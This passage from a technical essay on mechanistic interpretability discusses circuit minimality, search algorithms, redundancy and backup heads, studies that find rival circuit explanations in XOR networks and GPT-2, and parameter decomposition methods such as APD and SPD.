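Quasi-minimality doesn't rule out any circuit in this network, since even the full network has a component, v_1, whose removal changes the output. The circuit {v_1, …, v_5}, which the paper gives as an example of one that is only quasi-minimal, is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five components changes the output. Subset-minimal circuits can still work in different ways. For example, {v_1} reads x_2 directly, while {v_2, v_4} reconstructs it from x_1 and x_1 ⊕ x_2.

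### What each search can guarantee

The usual search is greedy. It starts with the full network, tests each component in turn, and removes it if the rest stays faithful. In the example above, this removes only v_6, regardless of the testing order, and leaves five components, although the smallest circuit has one.

A single pass doesn't guarantee even local minimality, because a component that was essential when the search tested it may become removable later. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed does guarantee it. A binary search is much faster. It puts the components in some order and removes the first half, then removes more if the remaining circuit is faithful and fewer if it is not. Because the full network is faithful and the empty circuit is not, the search always finds a component whose removal makes the circuit unfaithful. The resulting circuit is quasi-minimal,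 which can be a weak guarantee. For example, with the six components in numerical order, the binary search returns all of them.

The table shows how much computation these searches would need for GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 connections by Wu and Barez's count. A test is monotonic if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

| Search | Guarantee | Tests of faithfulness |
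|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | about 15 |
| One greedy pass | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | 32,491 |
| Repeated greedy passes | Locally minimal | up to 528 million |
| One greedy pass, monotonic test | Subset-minimal | 32,491 |

The last row can be proved by contradiction. Suppose the search returned a circuit that contained a smaller faithful circuit. Take any component in the returned circuit but not in the smaller one. When the search tested that component, the rest of the current circuit contained the smaller circuit, so the rest was faithful by monotonicity. The search would then have removed the component, which contradicts its presence in the returned circuit.

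The six-component network lacks this property, since {v_1} is faithful and {v_1, v_2} is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test of faithfulness has it. Their test requires the circuit to agree with the network on every input in a continuous range, even when the other components are set to any values they could take on inputs from a range at least as wide. If a circuit works with every value that some component might take, it still works when that component joins the circuit and computes its own value. The proof also assumes that any combination of activations taken from different inputs could occur together on a single input. This strong assumption fails when two components always carry the same value.

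The smallest circuit can be found using blocking sets. For a monotonic test, a blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network makes it unfaithful. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. Otherwise, removing some blocking set would leave the circuit intact, and by monotonicity the remaining network would be faithful. The smallest group that includes a component from every blocking set is a cardinally minimal circuit. The algorithm tests single components, then pairs, then triples, and so on. If it stops early, it still provides a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit.

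Hadad and colleagues' experiments use vision models from standard verification benchmarks. In the first, they ran the greedy search twice, once testing agreement on sampled inputs and once using verification software that proves agreement over a whole range of inputs. The components were neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Circuit size, sampled test | Share that held over the whole range | Circuit size, proven test | Average time, proven test |
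|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled test took less than a second on average, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the range. The proven circuits were only slightly larger, so a few missing components explain much of the difference in these cases. In another experiment, the team varied the values of the ablated components. Circuits found by setting those components to zero or to their average held over the full range of values only 33% to 63% of the time.

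Neither experiment used the combined test that the theorem requires. A third did, with blocking sets of up to three components, and some greedy circuits matched the lower bound exactly. Those circuits are the smallest possible if the theorem's assumptions hold. This approach is hard to scale because verification tools remain limited for state-of-the-art models, especially transformers.

### How hard the smallest circuit is to find

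Adolfi and colleagues studied how hard it is to find small circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as components. One of their problems is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the same output as the network on a given input. Many variants of this problem are NP-hard. Checking a candidate only requires running the circuit, but each additional neuron in the network doubles the number of candidates.

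A circuit that must agree with the network on every possible input is harder to find, because even checking one candidate means searching all inputs for a disagreement. Some of the problems Adolfi and colleagues study belong to a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. The difficulty remains for shallow networks, and for many of the problems, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee even an approximate answer. These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network may be easier, but Adolfi and colleagues argue that experiments so far suggest real networks are hard too.

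Wu and Barez provide some practical evidence that when a search returns a large circuit, the network may still contain a much smaller one. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has 386,713 connections. On astronomy questions from the MMLU benchmark, a standard method that scores connections individually needed about 100,000 of them to do better than a random selection. Wu and Barez then sampled several candidate circuits for each question and kept the best. Across MMLU questions, circuits with 1.3% of the connections (about 5,000) recovered roughly 60% of the model's performance on average. They attribute the larger circuits partly to scoring connections one at a time, since the effect of corrupting two connections together is not the sum of their separate effects.

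### Two pathways that each suffice

Even a perfect search for the smallest circuit can fail to find the network's mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. The input X is 0 or 1, and two components, A and B, each copy it. The output Y is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1, so Y always equals X.

If a researcher sets B to 0, Y equals A, which equals X. The circuit {A} is therefore faithful, and so is {B}. The empty circuit always outputs 0 and is unfaithful, so both one-pathway circuits are cardinally minimal. Collecting more prompts doesn't help to choose between them, because both are correct on every possible input.

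| Test | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to 0 | Y still equals X | A is not needed |
| Set B to 0 | Y still equals X | B is not needed |
| Set both to 0 | Y is always 0 | At least one is needed |
| Completeness of {A}: remove A from circuit and network | The circuit outputs 0, the network outputs X | {A} omits something |
| Completeness of {A, B}: remove any part from both | Circuit and network always agree | {A, B} omits nothing |

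Someone who used only single ablations would conclude that neither component matters. A greedy search would remove whichever component it tested first and then have to keep the other, so the order of testing would determine which one pathway it returned. The only complete circuit is {A, B}, but it fails all four notions of minimality, even quasi-minimality, because it stays faithful after losing either component.

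No reasonable rule for choosing among the smallest circuits can break the tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats them alike must rate the two circuits equally. A rule that favoured the lower-numbered component would choose one, but only because of how the components were numbered.

A regression on random masks does better here. When X is 1, switching on A changes the output only if B is off, so the average effect of A equals the share of runs in which B is off. If each component is off in half the runs, A and B both have an effect of 0.5, and the Lasso with a moderate penalty keeps both. If each is off in only 5% of runs, the effects shrink to 0.05 and a penalty could easily remove both. Mild ablations can therefore hide redundancy, because they rarely switch off both components together. This happens in one run in 400 when each is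 off 5% of the time, compared with one in four when each is off half the time.

### Which remedy helps with which problem

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates underdetermination, which it calls underspecification, from causal redundancy, which it calls overdetermination. It recommends reducing underdetermination by restricting which explanations researchers admit, for example to sparse or minimal ones. For causal redundancy, it recommends testing the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

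The example with two pathways supports the advice about redundancy. Admitting only the smallest circuits leaves {A} and {B} tied and excludes {A, B}, the only circuit that describes both pathways. An additional intervention is more useful. If a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it does not contain A. Setting B to 1 refutes {A} in the same way, and only {A, B} predicts every result correctly.

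Ordinary ablations would also have been enough if the researcher had compared their results with each circuit's predictions. The circuit {A} predicts that setting A to 0 turns the output off, but the network's output does not change. The standard faithfulness test misses this because it sets only components outside the circuit to 0. Replacing those components with values from other inputs would also have exposed the problem. With B fixed at 1, the circuit {A} outputs 1 even when X is 0, so it would fail the stricter test that Hadad and colleagues use.

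These interventions show that neither pathway is the whole mechanism, although each suffices when the other is set to 0. It would be accurate to report that the network contains two pathways and that either one is enough.

The advice about underdetermination is less reliable. In the earlier three-feature example, preferring sparsity led to a single explanation, C alone, but the network used A and B. A restriction can also leave more than one explanation. Simas gives a case with two inputs where only the combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) are listed, and they require different responses. Either input distinguishes them, so there are two smallest sufficient sets, and minimality does not settle which is right. More data does settle it when the other two combinations are added and the response turns out to follow the first input, because that input alone is then the only smallest set.

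The two examples look the same under observation alone, because on ordinary inputs A and B are either both 0 or both 1, just like Simas's two inputs. Interventions supply the missing combinations, (0, 1) and (1, 0). Simas proves that when every combination is allowed, exactly one smallest set of inputs determines the response, and it contains each input that can change the response while the others stay fixed. For Y with inputs A and B, that set is {A, B}, because A changes Y when B is 0, and B changes Y when A is 0.

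Richer interventions can therefore help with both problems. Restricting the explanations helps only with underdetermination, and only if the restriction is true of the network, but it is still useful when interventions take a lot of compute or when nobody knows which ones to try. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that the separating interventions in its example were known in advance, and that finding them is an open problem in a large network, where redundancy can depend on the context. Testing every joint ablation isn't feasible, because large networks have too many pairs and triples of components.

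### Backup heads and self-repair

Redundancy also occurs in real language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2023 work by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, who found that ablating components identified as important can fail to change a model's behaviour because other pathways compensate. They called this form of self-repair the hydra effect. It makes up for part of the damage from an ablation.

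A backup head is an attention head that contributes little in normal operation and takes over when another head fails. The two pathways above, by contrast, are both always active. Suppose a main head normally adds 3 to the score of the correct answer. A backup head in a later layer normally adds nothing, but it adds 2 when the main head is off.

| Ablated | Main head adds | Backup head adds | Total | Drop |
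|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Main head | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Backup head | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Ablating the main head alone lowers the score by 1, a third of what the head normally contributes. Ablating the backup head alone doesn't change the score, but ablating both heads lowers it by 3. A method that ranks heads by single ablations would therefore underrate the main head and ignore the backup.

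Unlike in the example with two pathways, minimality can distinguish between the heads here. If a faithful circuit has to recover 90% of the score, the main head qualifies on its own, but the backup, which recovers 67%, does not. The smallest circuit then correctly identifies the head the network relies on for ordinary prompts. It is incomplete, however, because removing the main head leaves the network with a score of 2 but the circuit with a score of 0. A developer who switched off the smallest circuit to remove a dangerous behaviour would leave two thirds of the score in place.

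As in the earlier example of causes at different depths, a researcher can measure the main head's direct effect by holding every later component at its usual output. The backup then stays at 0, and switching off the main head gives the full drop of 3. This method doesn't require knowing which head is the backup, but it misses any effect the main head has through later components.

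## Experiments that search for rival explanations

A search for a circuit normally ends with one that is faithful enough, so a single run can't show whether the network contains others. Researchers have to look for rivals deliberately. They can test every possible explanation in a tiny network. In a language model, they can steer the search away from circuits it has already found, or repeat it on different inputs. Such studies have found many rivals, but the researchers disagree about whether the rivals are different mechanisms.

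### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough for a computer to list all its subgraphs. They searched for explanations in two directions.

One experiment began with a search for circuits. It tested every subgraph of a neural network by itself, with all other neurons and connections removed, and kept those that gave the right output on all the validation data. The next step was to interpret each neuron in these perfect circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A gate was acceptable if its values matched the neuron's activations, given the gates already assigned to the neurons that feed it. The network contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations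 in total.

Researchers started with two candidate formulas for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. They tested each proposed mapping with interchange interventions, replacing activations with those from another input and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 mappings that passed every test, including some for each formula.

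Some of these explanations agree on everything the network does on ordinary inputs. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. The first two differ only in the final gate. If P and Q are the values of the two neurons in the last hidden layer, one gives the output as "not P" and the other as "Q and not P".

| Inputs | P | Q | not P | Q and not P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
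| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No input produces this | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

More inputs can't separate the two interpretations, but intervening to set both neurons to their low values could. Many of the 45,500 explanations may reflect this kind of underdetermination, because the circuit-first search did not intervene on individual neurons. The algorithm-first search did intervene on them, but rival explanations remained. In the second network, 4 of 56 formulas for XOR passed its tests, and one of them passed with "A or B" located in either of two neurons. If both neurons really carry that value, the ambiguity is a property of the network itself.

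As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. The circuit medians are also underestimates, because the search skipped the densest circuits to save time. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

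Training a network to compute several gates at once had the opposite effect. The counts fell significantly as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not change significantly after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected the counts to fall because a network trained on more tasks should use its neurons more efficiently. If they are right, the number of rivals depends on a network's spare capacity, and nobody knows how much of it a language model has for any one task.

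The number of explanations can rise even as the number of circuits falls. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6. But it raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400, so the total number of interpretations more than doubled.

Preferring sparser explanations did not leave only one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also question whether it should, asking if a researcher ought to reject an entirely different account of a network because it involves one more node.

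Another experiment used a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its first layers have 784 and 128 units, but its last layers have only three neurons each, and the search found 3,209 valid circuits in this final part. Any valid circuit for the first part can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. A larger network can therefore have the same problem, but the search covered only a part as small as the XOR networks.

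Several explanations also passed these tests in networks with random weights that happened to compute a logic gate without training. This is only a limited problem for the tests, since the networks do compute the gate, but it shows that passing them is no evidence that a mechanism was learned.

### How much freedom the mapping has

Méloux and colleagues required each variable of the algorithm to map to its own group of neurons. Without such a restriction, interchange tests become very easy to pass.

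Suppose a hidden layer of an XOR network has a different activation vector for each of the four inputs, and a researcher may use any function to translate between these vectors and an algorithm's variables. The algorithm computes P = "A or B" and Q = "A and B", then outputs "P and not Q". The researcher labels each of the four vectors with its input's values of P and Q. An intervention can also set P = 0 and Q = 1, a combination that no input produces and for which the algorithm outputs 0. Every test succeeds if the researcher assigns this combination to any unused vector from which the later layers output 0.

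The same method works for an algorithm that computes "A and not B" and "B and not A" and outputs 1 if either is true. The unused combination has both variables equal to 1, so the researcher picks a vector that leads to an output of 1. Both algorithms pass perfectly no matter how the network computes XOR, because the mapping is a lookup table that the researcher filled in to make them pass. A perfect score is therefore informative only if the mapping is too simple to produce that score on its own. Many researchers allow only linear mappings, but this assumes something about how the network stores information, and that assumption needs separate support.

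### Two subgraphs for one task

Because nobody can list every circuit in a language model, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changes the circuit search so that it avoids what it has already found. The main experiments use GPT-2 small and a popular test called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to", and the model is correct if it gives "Jason" a higher probability than "Dustin".

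Their method gives each of the network's roughly 32,500 connections a learned score l_e, which determines whether the connection is on or off. Training adjusts the scores to minimise

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

The first term rewards the selected subgraph for doing the task when every other connection is set to zero. The next two penalise using many connections and leaving a remainder that can still do the task. The last term, which is new, penalises reusing connections from earlier subgraphs. It is the sum of σ(l_e) over those connections, R, divided by the total number of connections, where σ maps each score to the range from 0 to 1. The weights of GPT-2 never change.

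| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy by itself | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two subgraphs share 96 (4.1%) of the 2,351 connections that appear in at least one of them. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but two random selections of these sizes would share only about 46. Without the overlap penalty, two runs with different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%. The subgraphs mostly use the same components but connect them differently. Each uses about 70% of the components, and 64% of the components that appear in at least one subgraph appear in both.

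The same procedure found pairs of subgraphs for eight other benchmarks, including one in which the model must continue "Margaret is describing" with "herself" and not "himself". The subgraphs' accuracies ranged from 91% to 100%, and the overlap within each pair ranged from about 5% to 11%.

For indirect object identification, the researchers then collected 20 subgraphs, with an average of 929 connections and an average accuracy of 99.6%. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20, while 7,382 appeared in at least one. The shrinking intersection is weak evidence by itself, because adding another subgraph can never enlarge it. The subgraphs also overlap much more than they would by chance. Twenty independent random selections of this size would almost certainly have no connection common to all 20, and would together cover about 14,300 connections.

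The 11 shared connections alone reached more than 90% accuracy. An exhaustive search among them found three that together reached 86.7%: one from the input to the first multi-layer perceptron, one from there to an attention head in the eleventh layer, and one from that head to the output.

| Removed from the full network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
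| Any two of the three | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that none of the three connections is indispensable on its own, but the network fails when any two are missing. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, they found no subgraph with an accuracy above 80% on the full task.

A subgraph without the three connections succeeded only after the researchers split the prompts by the order of the names. In one half the answer is always the first name mentioned, and in the other it is always the second. A subgraph can therefore solve either half by copying the name in a fixed position, without computing who is giving something to whom. Success on these easier tasks is weak evidence that the three connections are unnecessary for the original one.

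### Found or constructed?

A search that adjusts a switch on each of 32,500 connections may construct a solution that the network never uses. Each prompt is one sample here, and it constrains the search only weakly, because the right name only has to outrank the wrong one. There are roughly 10^2,170 possible subgraphs of 1,158 connections. If a random one had an even chance of being right on each prompt, independently of the others, about one in 10^301 would be right on 1,000 prompts. That would leave roughly 10^1,870 subgraphs with perfect scores by chance.

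Real subgraphs don't behave like coin tosses, so this calculation only shows that a perfect score proves little unless the test uses new prompts. Chen and colleagues don't report how many prompts they used to train the masks or whether they measured accuracy on separate ones. All the prompts come from 15 sentence templates, so even new prompts with different names would closely resemble the old ones.

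Luck can't explain the subgraph with three connections, because only 165 such subgraphs can be formed from 11 connections. But that subgraph may solve the task differently from the full network. Its connection into the attention head supplies only what the head copies. Nothing reaches the inputs that determine where the head attends, so with everything else at zero, it attends equally to all earlier words. Every prompt contains the wrong name twice and the right name once. If the head lowers the probability of each name it attends to, it will lower the wrong name's probability more and produce the right answer merely because the wrong name appears more often. The full network can direct its attention, so it need not rely on how often each name appears. One could test this with prompts that mention both names equally often.

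All 20 subgraphs in the larger collection contain the same three connections, and removing just those three reduces the network's accuracy to 31%. Measuring accuracy after removing a whole subgraph therefore provides little evidence about whether the network relies on the other 900 or so connections in a typical subgraph.

It also counts against the idea that A and B are separate pathways, each sufficient in the full network. If they were, B could still do the task after A was removed, as in the earlier example of causal redundancy. But removing A lowers accuracy to 46%, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections remain. Either the 96 connections that A and B share are essential, or B works only when most of the network is switched off.

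Further experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that stricter requirements reduce the number of rivals. They used Edge Pruning, another method that learns a mask, with two different objectives. When circuits only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, 35 of the 644 connections that appeared in any run appeared in all of them. When circuits had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word, 226 of 787 did.

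The type of ablation also affected how much the circuits overlapped. ACDC, a greedy search that removes one connection at a time, found different circuits depending on the order in which it visited the attention heads within each layer. When it replaced removed activations with values from other inputs, the circuits had 174 connections in common out of 608. When it set removed activations to zero, the circuits had 302 in common out of 6,951. Setting most of a network to zero takes it far from normal operation, so the result is better evidence of what the remaining components can do than of what they normally do.

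A comparison with random networks, like the earlier one for classifiers, would address the objection more directly, but Chen and colleagues do not report one.

### What the counting argument covers

Chen and colleagues also give a four-step mathematical argument that rival circuits should be common. It assumes that the network has no normalisation layers and that each connection contributes a fixed amount to the outputs, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects.

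1. Describe each connection by D numbers, which are its effects on every output the researcher checks, over all prompts. Let B be the largest of these effects in absolute value.
2. Divide the space of possible sums into cells of width δ. For circuits with s connections, there are at most about (2sB/δ + 1)^D cells.
3. If there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must fall into the same cell, so their outputs differ by at most δ. If the average cell holds enough circuits, some pair in the same cell also has little overlap.
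4. If the network's preferred answer leads every other answer by more than twice the total error, such small differences cannot change its predictions.

Step 3 shows only that the two circuits agree with each other. Their agreement with the full network is a separate assumption that holds only if each circuit's outputs stay close to the full network's outputs.

The condition in step 3 also limits how many outputs the researcher can check. The theorem treats each attention head and each perceptron as one connection, which gives 156 connections for GPT-2 small. If δ equals B, there can be more circuits than cells only when D, the number of outputs, is about 20 or less. A finer count, with 32,500 connections and circuits of 1,158 connections, raises that limit to about 640. A single prompt has about 50,000 outputs, one for each possible next token, so even with the finer count, the condition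 can hold only if the researcher ignores nearly all of them.

The counting argument therefore describes underdetermination, because there are more ways to choose connections than there are distinguishable results. This guarantees that rival explanations exist, but the guarantee disappears as the researcher checks more outputs. Rivals may still exist then, since a trained network can contain duplicated computations, but counting can't establish that they do.

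### Seventy-five circuits and a shared core

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) also find circuits that differ in structure, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They study whether a language model uses different circuits for common and rare words when the task stays the same. Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers.

In the copying task, the model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the same five words again, and must give the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the model's training data. Each band had 703 lowercase words and the same mix of word lengths. A fifth condition sampled from all four bands in proportion to frequency. The researchers ran the search three times for each condition on each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.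 Each run used a new sample of words, and together the runs produced 75 circuits. Each search used 1,050 sequences for training and another 450 for validation and testing.

The experiment used ACDC to find circuits, replacing removed activations with values from a corrupted sequence in which random words took the place of the repeated ones. The circuits differed between word-frequency bands and were larger for rare words. A researcher who compared only the circuits' structure could conclude that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

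To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran each circuit on the words of every other band. If the connections found only in the rare-word circuit were specialised, they should help mainly with rare words, but they helped in all bands. The researchers also built a core from the connections that most bands shared, and in the four larger models it recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. They then swapped internal activations between sequences from different bands and found them interchangeable.

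Even within one band, the three repeated searches returned different circuits, perhaps because some connections can replace each other. When two connections are interchangeable, ACDC keeps only one, as the greedy search did in the earlier example with two pathways, and small differences between samples can decide which. Bayat Makou and colleagues infer that the method samples from an equivalence class of circuits that differ in structure but perform the same function.

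A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a real difference. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, each signalled by a different cue. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the trained models used different groups of components for the two rules. In those six, the tests detected differences in both structure and function.

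Accuracy also depended on whether the evaluation kept only the connections that the search selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The extra connections can make circuits with different structures appear equally faithful.

The transfer test shows that the circuits are not specialised by frequency, but it does not show that they use the same algorithm, since two different methods of copying could both work on all words. The shared core and the interchangeable activations are better evidence for a single computation. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement also found different circuits that transferred between bands, with a shared core that recovered nearly all of their accuracy. The smallest accuracy advantage that the copying tests could reliably detect ranged from 0.013 to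 0.026 depending on the model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The copying tests also did not cover differences between word positions or between features within a component.

The evidence in the two papers is more similar than their titles would lead a reader to expect. Both papers report circuits that vary widely around a small core, which can do most of the task alone. Chen and colleagues count circuits with different connections as different mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues count circuits that perform the same computation as one mechanism. Chen and colleagues also used a penalty to steer their search towards circuits with different connections, which Bayat Makou and colleagues did not do.

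### Does an explanation have to be unique?

For researchers who want to know the algorithm a network really runs, two incompatible explanations that pass the same tests show that the tests are too weak. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria for this goal, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states, or requiring researchers to show that any component they leave out has no causal role. They also recommend testing an explanation in several independent ways instead of maximising one score.

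The demand for uniqueness can be met even when several small circuits are each sufficient. In the earlier example, either component A or component B suffices, but the only complete account is that the network has both. Researchers therefore cannot count GPT-2's mechanisms by counting its sufficient subgraphs. They can accept that each subgraph Chen and colleagues found shows what part of the network can do, and still ask how the whole network normally does the task.

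Others need an explanation only to predict and control behaviour. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about this. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that some interventions work by activating normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanations misrepresent the network. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that their own method's explanations were useful because the method still let people predict and manipulate the model.

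This standard is reasonable for many purposes, but rival explanations can still cause problems. "Not P" and "Q and not P" make the same predictions until something sets both neurons low, which further training could do. Control is harder still, because a backup circuit can take over when another is deleted. Someone with a purely practical aim may therefore also have to search for rival explanations.

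Bayat Makou and colleagues' results suggest a third answer, which is to report the whole equivalence class. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This gives a stable core, but it can omit a necessary step if several connections can perform it and each appears in only some runs. A fuller report would also list which connections can replace each other.

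Whether two circuits are equivalent depends on the tests, however. Circuits that are interchangeable on common and rare words might differ on longer sequences. The one-component circuits {A} and {B} looked equivalent until an intervention switched on the missing component. Any claim that two circuits are the same therefore has to include the inputs and interventions on which they agreed.

A unique explanation may not always be achievable. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They add that scientists often accept several explanations of one phenomenon because these answer different questions or work at different levels of detail. That reason does not apply to the explanations in their own experiments, which all describe the same behaviour of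 the same network by the same criteria.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the rival explanations predict different results for some feasible experiment. If they do, as with the two final gates of the XOR circuit, researchers can run that experiment and reject at least one of them. If no experiment could separate them, claiming that one is correct adds nothing testable. Researchers usually don't know which case applies to a large network, because they have tested only a small fraction of the possible interventions.

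## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers can check whether preferring sparse or minimal explanations leads to the right one by using networks built to run a particular algorithm, or trained on a task so simple that the mechanism is hardly in doubt. They can't do this with GPT-2, because when they disagree about how many mechanisms it uses for a task, there is no known answer to compare against.

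### Planting a mechanism

Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Suppose the program must report, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the text "x a x b", the answers are 1, 0.5, 0.67 and 0.5. The network can mark each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then use an attention head to average the marks by attending equally to all positions so far. No training takes place, so the researcher knows the purpose of every weight.

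A circuit search can then run on the network as if the program were unknown. If 10 of the network's 1,000 connections implement the program, and the search returns 12, including 9 of those 10, it has made three false selections and missed one connection. Faithfulness can't replace these counts, because a circuit with the wrong connections may still reproduce every output.

Compiled networks are probably easier to analyse than trained ones. Tracr gives each of the program's variables its own dimensions in the residual stream, and any part of the network the program doesn't need does nothing. A search for the mechanism therefore starts with the right candidates, and there are no backup heads to complicate it.

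InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, assigns each step of a known algorithm to a component and trains the network by gradient descent, so the weights look more like those of an ordinary network. Training replaces a component's activation with its value on another input and penalises the network unless its output changes as the algorithm predicts. It does the same to components outside the planted circuit, but penalises any change in the output. This training also discourages redundancy, because a backup that compensated for a replaced activation would incur a penalty. A good score on such a network therefore shows that a search can find a circuit when there is only one, which is the most doubtful assumption to make about GPT-2.

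### Splitting the weights into components

A compiled network tells the researcher which variables to look for. Parameter decomposition is a more ambitious approach that has to find the network's parts without being given neurons, heads or latents as candidates. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and writes it as a sum,

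θ = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C

where each component P_c has as many entries as the whole network. Ideally, each component is one mechanism. Braun and colleagues impose three requirements:

- **Faithfulness:** the components must add up to the original weights. (This differs from the faithfulness of a circuit, which concerns behaviour.)
- **Minimality:** on any input, as few components as possible should be enough to reproduce the network's output.
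- **Simplicity:** each component should involve as little computation as possible, which they measure roughly by the rank of its matrices. A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes a single direction.

The faithfulness requirement, that the components sum to the network's weights, barely constrains them. One can choose all but the last component at random, then set the last to the network's weights minus the sum of the others. In one of Braun and colleagues' experiments, 130 components had to add up to 100,000 weights. Each weight gives one equation with 130 unknowns, one per component, so there were 100,000 equations in 13 million unknowns.

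A small example shows how the other requirements narrow the choice. Suppose a weight matrix has two columns, u and v, that point in different directions. The layer outputs u when only feature 1 is present and v when only feature 2 is present. Each row of the table shows one way to split the matrix [u, v] into parts that add up to it.

| Component 1 | Component 2 | Needed for feature 1 alone | Rank of each needed component |
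|---|---|---|---|
| [½u, ½v] | [½u, ½v] | both | 2 |
| [u, v] | [0, 0] | component 1 | 2 |
| [u, 0] | [0, v] | component 1 | 1 |

Minimality rules out the split into halves, and simplicity rules out keeping the matrix whole. The remaining split has one component for each feature.

To train the components, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each one contributes to the output on a given input. It keeps the k components with the largest contributions, runs the network with only those, and adjusts them until the output matches the original. A penalty on the singular values of the active components' matrices keeps those components simple. The researcher has to choose k, just as they would choose the number of active latents in a TopK SAE.

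### What the toy models showed

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small trained networks. They inferred from the task what mechanisms each network should have, rather than planting the mechanisms themselves.

The first network compresses its input features into fewer dimensions and then restores them. Each feature uses only its own column of the weight matrix, so there should be one component per column. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the average cosine similarity between a true column and its best-matching learned column was 0.996, but the learned columns were about 6% too short. With 5 features in 2 dimensions, the directions matched equally well, but the learned columns were about 11% too short and training was unstable.

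The second network has to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so most functions share neurons. APD found a component for each function. When Braun and colleagues switched off half of the components but kept those for the current input, the output usually changed little. But some components also partly computed a second function, and this happened more often in the third network, which spreads its 50 neurons over two layers.

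These results required extensive tuning, and the right components were hard to find if k was too high or too low. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) therefore replaced much of the method. Its version, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which a researcher can later group into larger components. SPD trains a small function to predict the importance of each subcomponent on each input, as a number g between 0 and 1, instead of fixing k. It then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and the network must still produce its original output. A penalty pushes every g towards zero, so a subcomponent counts as important only if weakening it would change the output.

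The random strengths do more than estimate importance. Suppose a researcher adds a third component to the earlier example and chooses the split

[u, tu], [0, v], [0, −tu]

for some number t. The components add up to [u, v] and all have rank one. If only one feature is ever present at a time, component 1 is enough for feature 1 and component 2 for feature 2. The third component is never needed, so t can be anything. APD's penalty on the size of active components favours t = 0. SPD rules out other values more directly. When feature 2 is present, components 1 and 3 count as unimportant, so the output should be v at any strength of either. But with component 1 on and component 3 off, the output is v + tu, which is correct only if t is zero.

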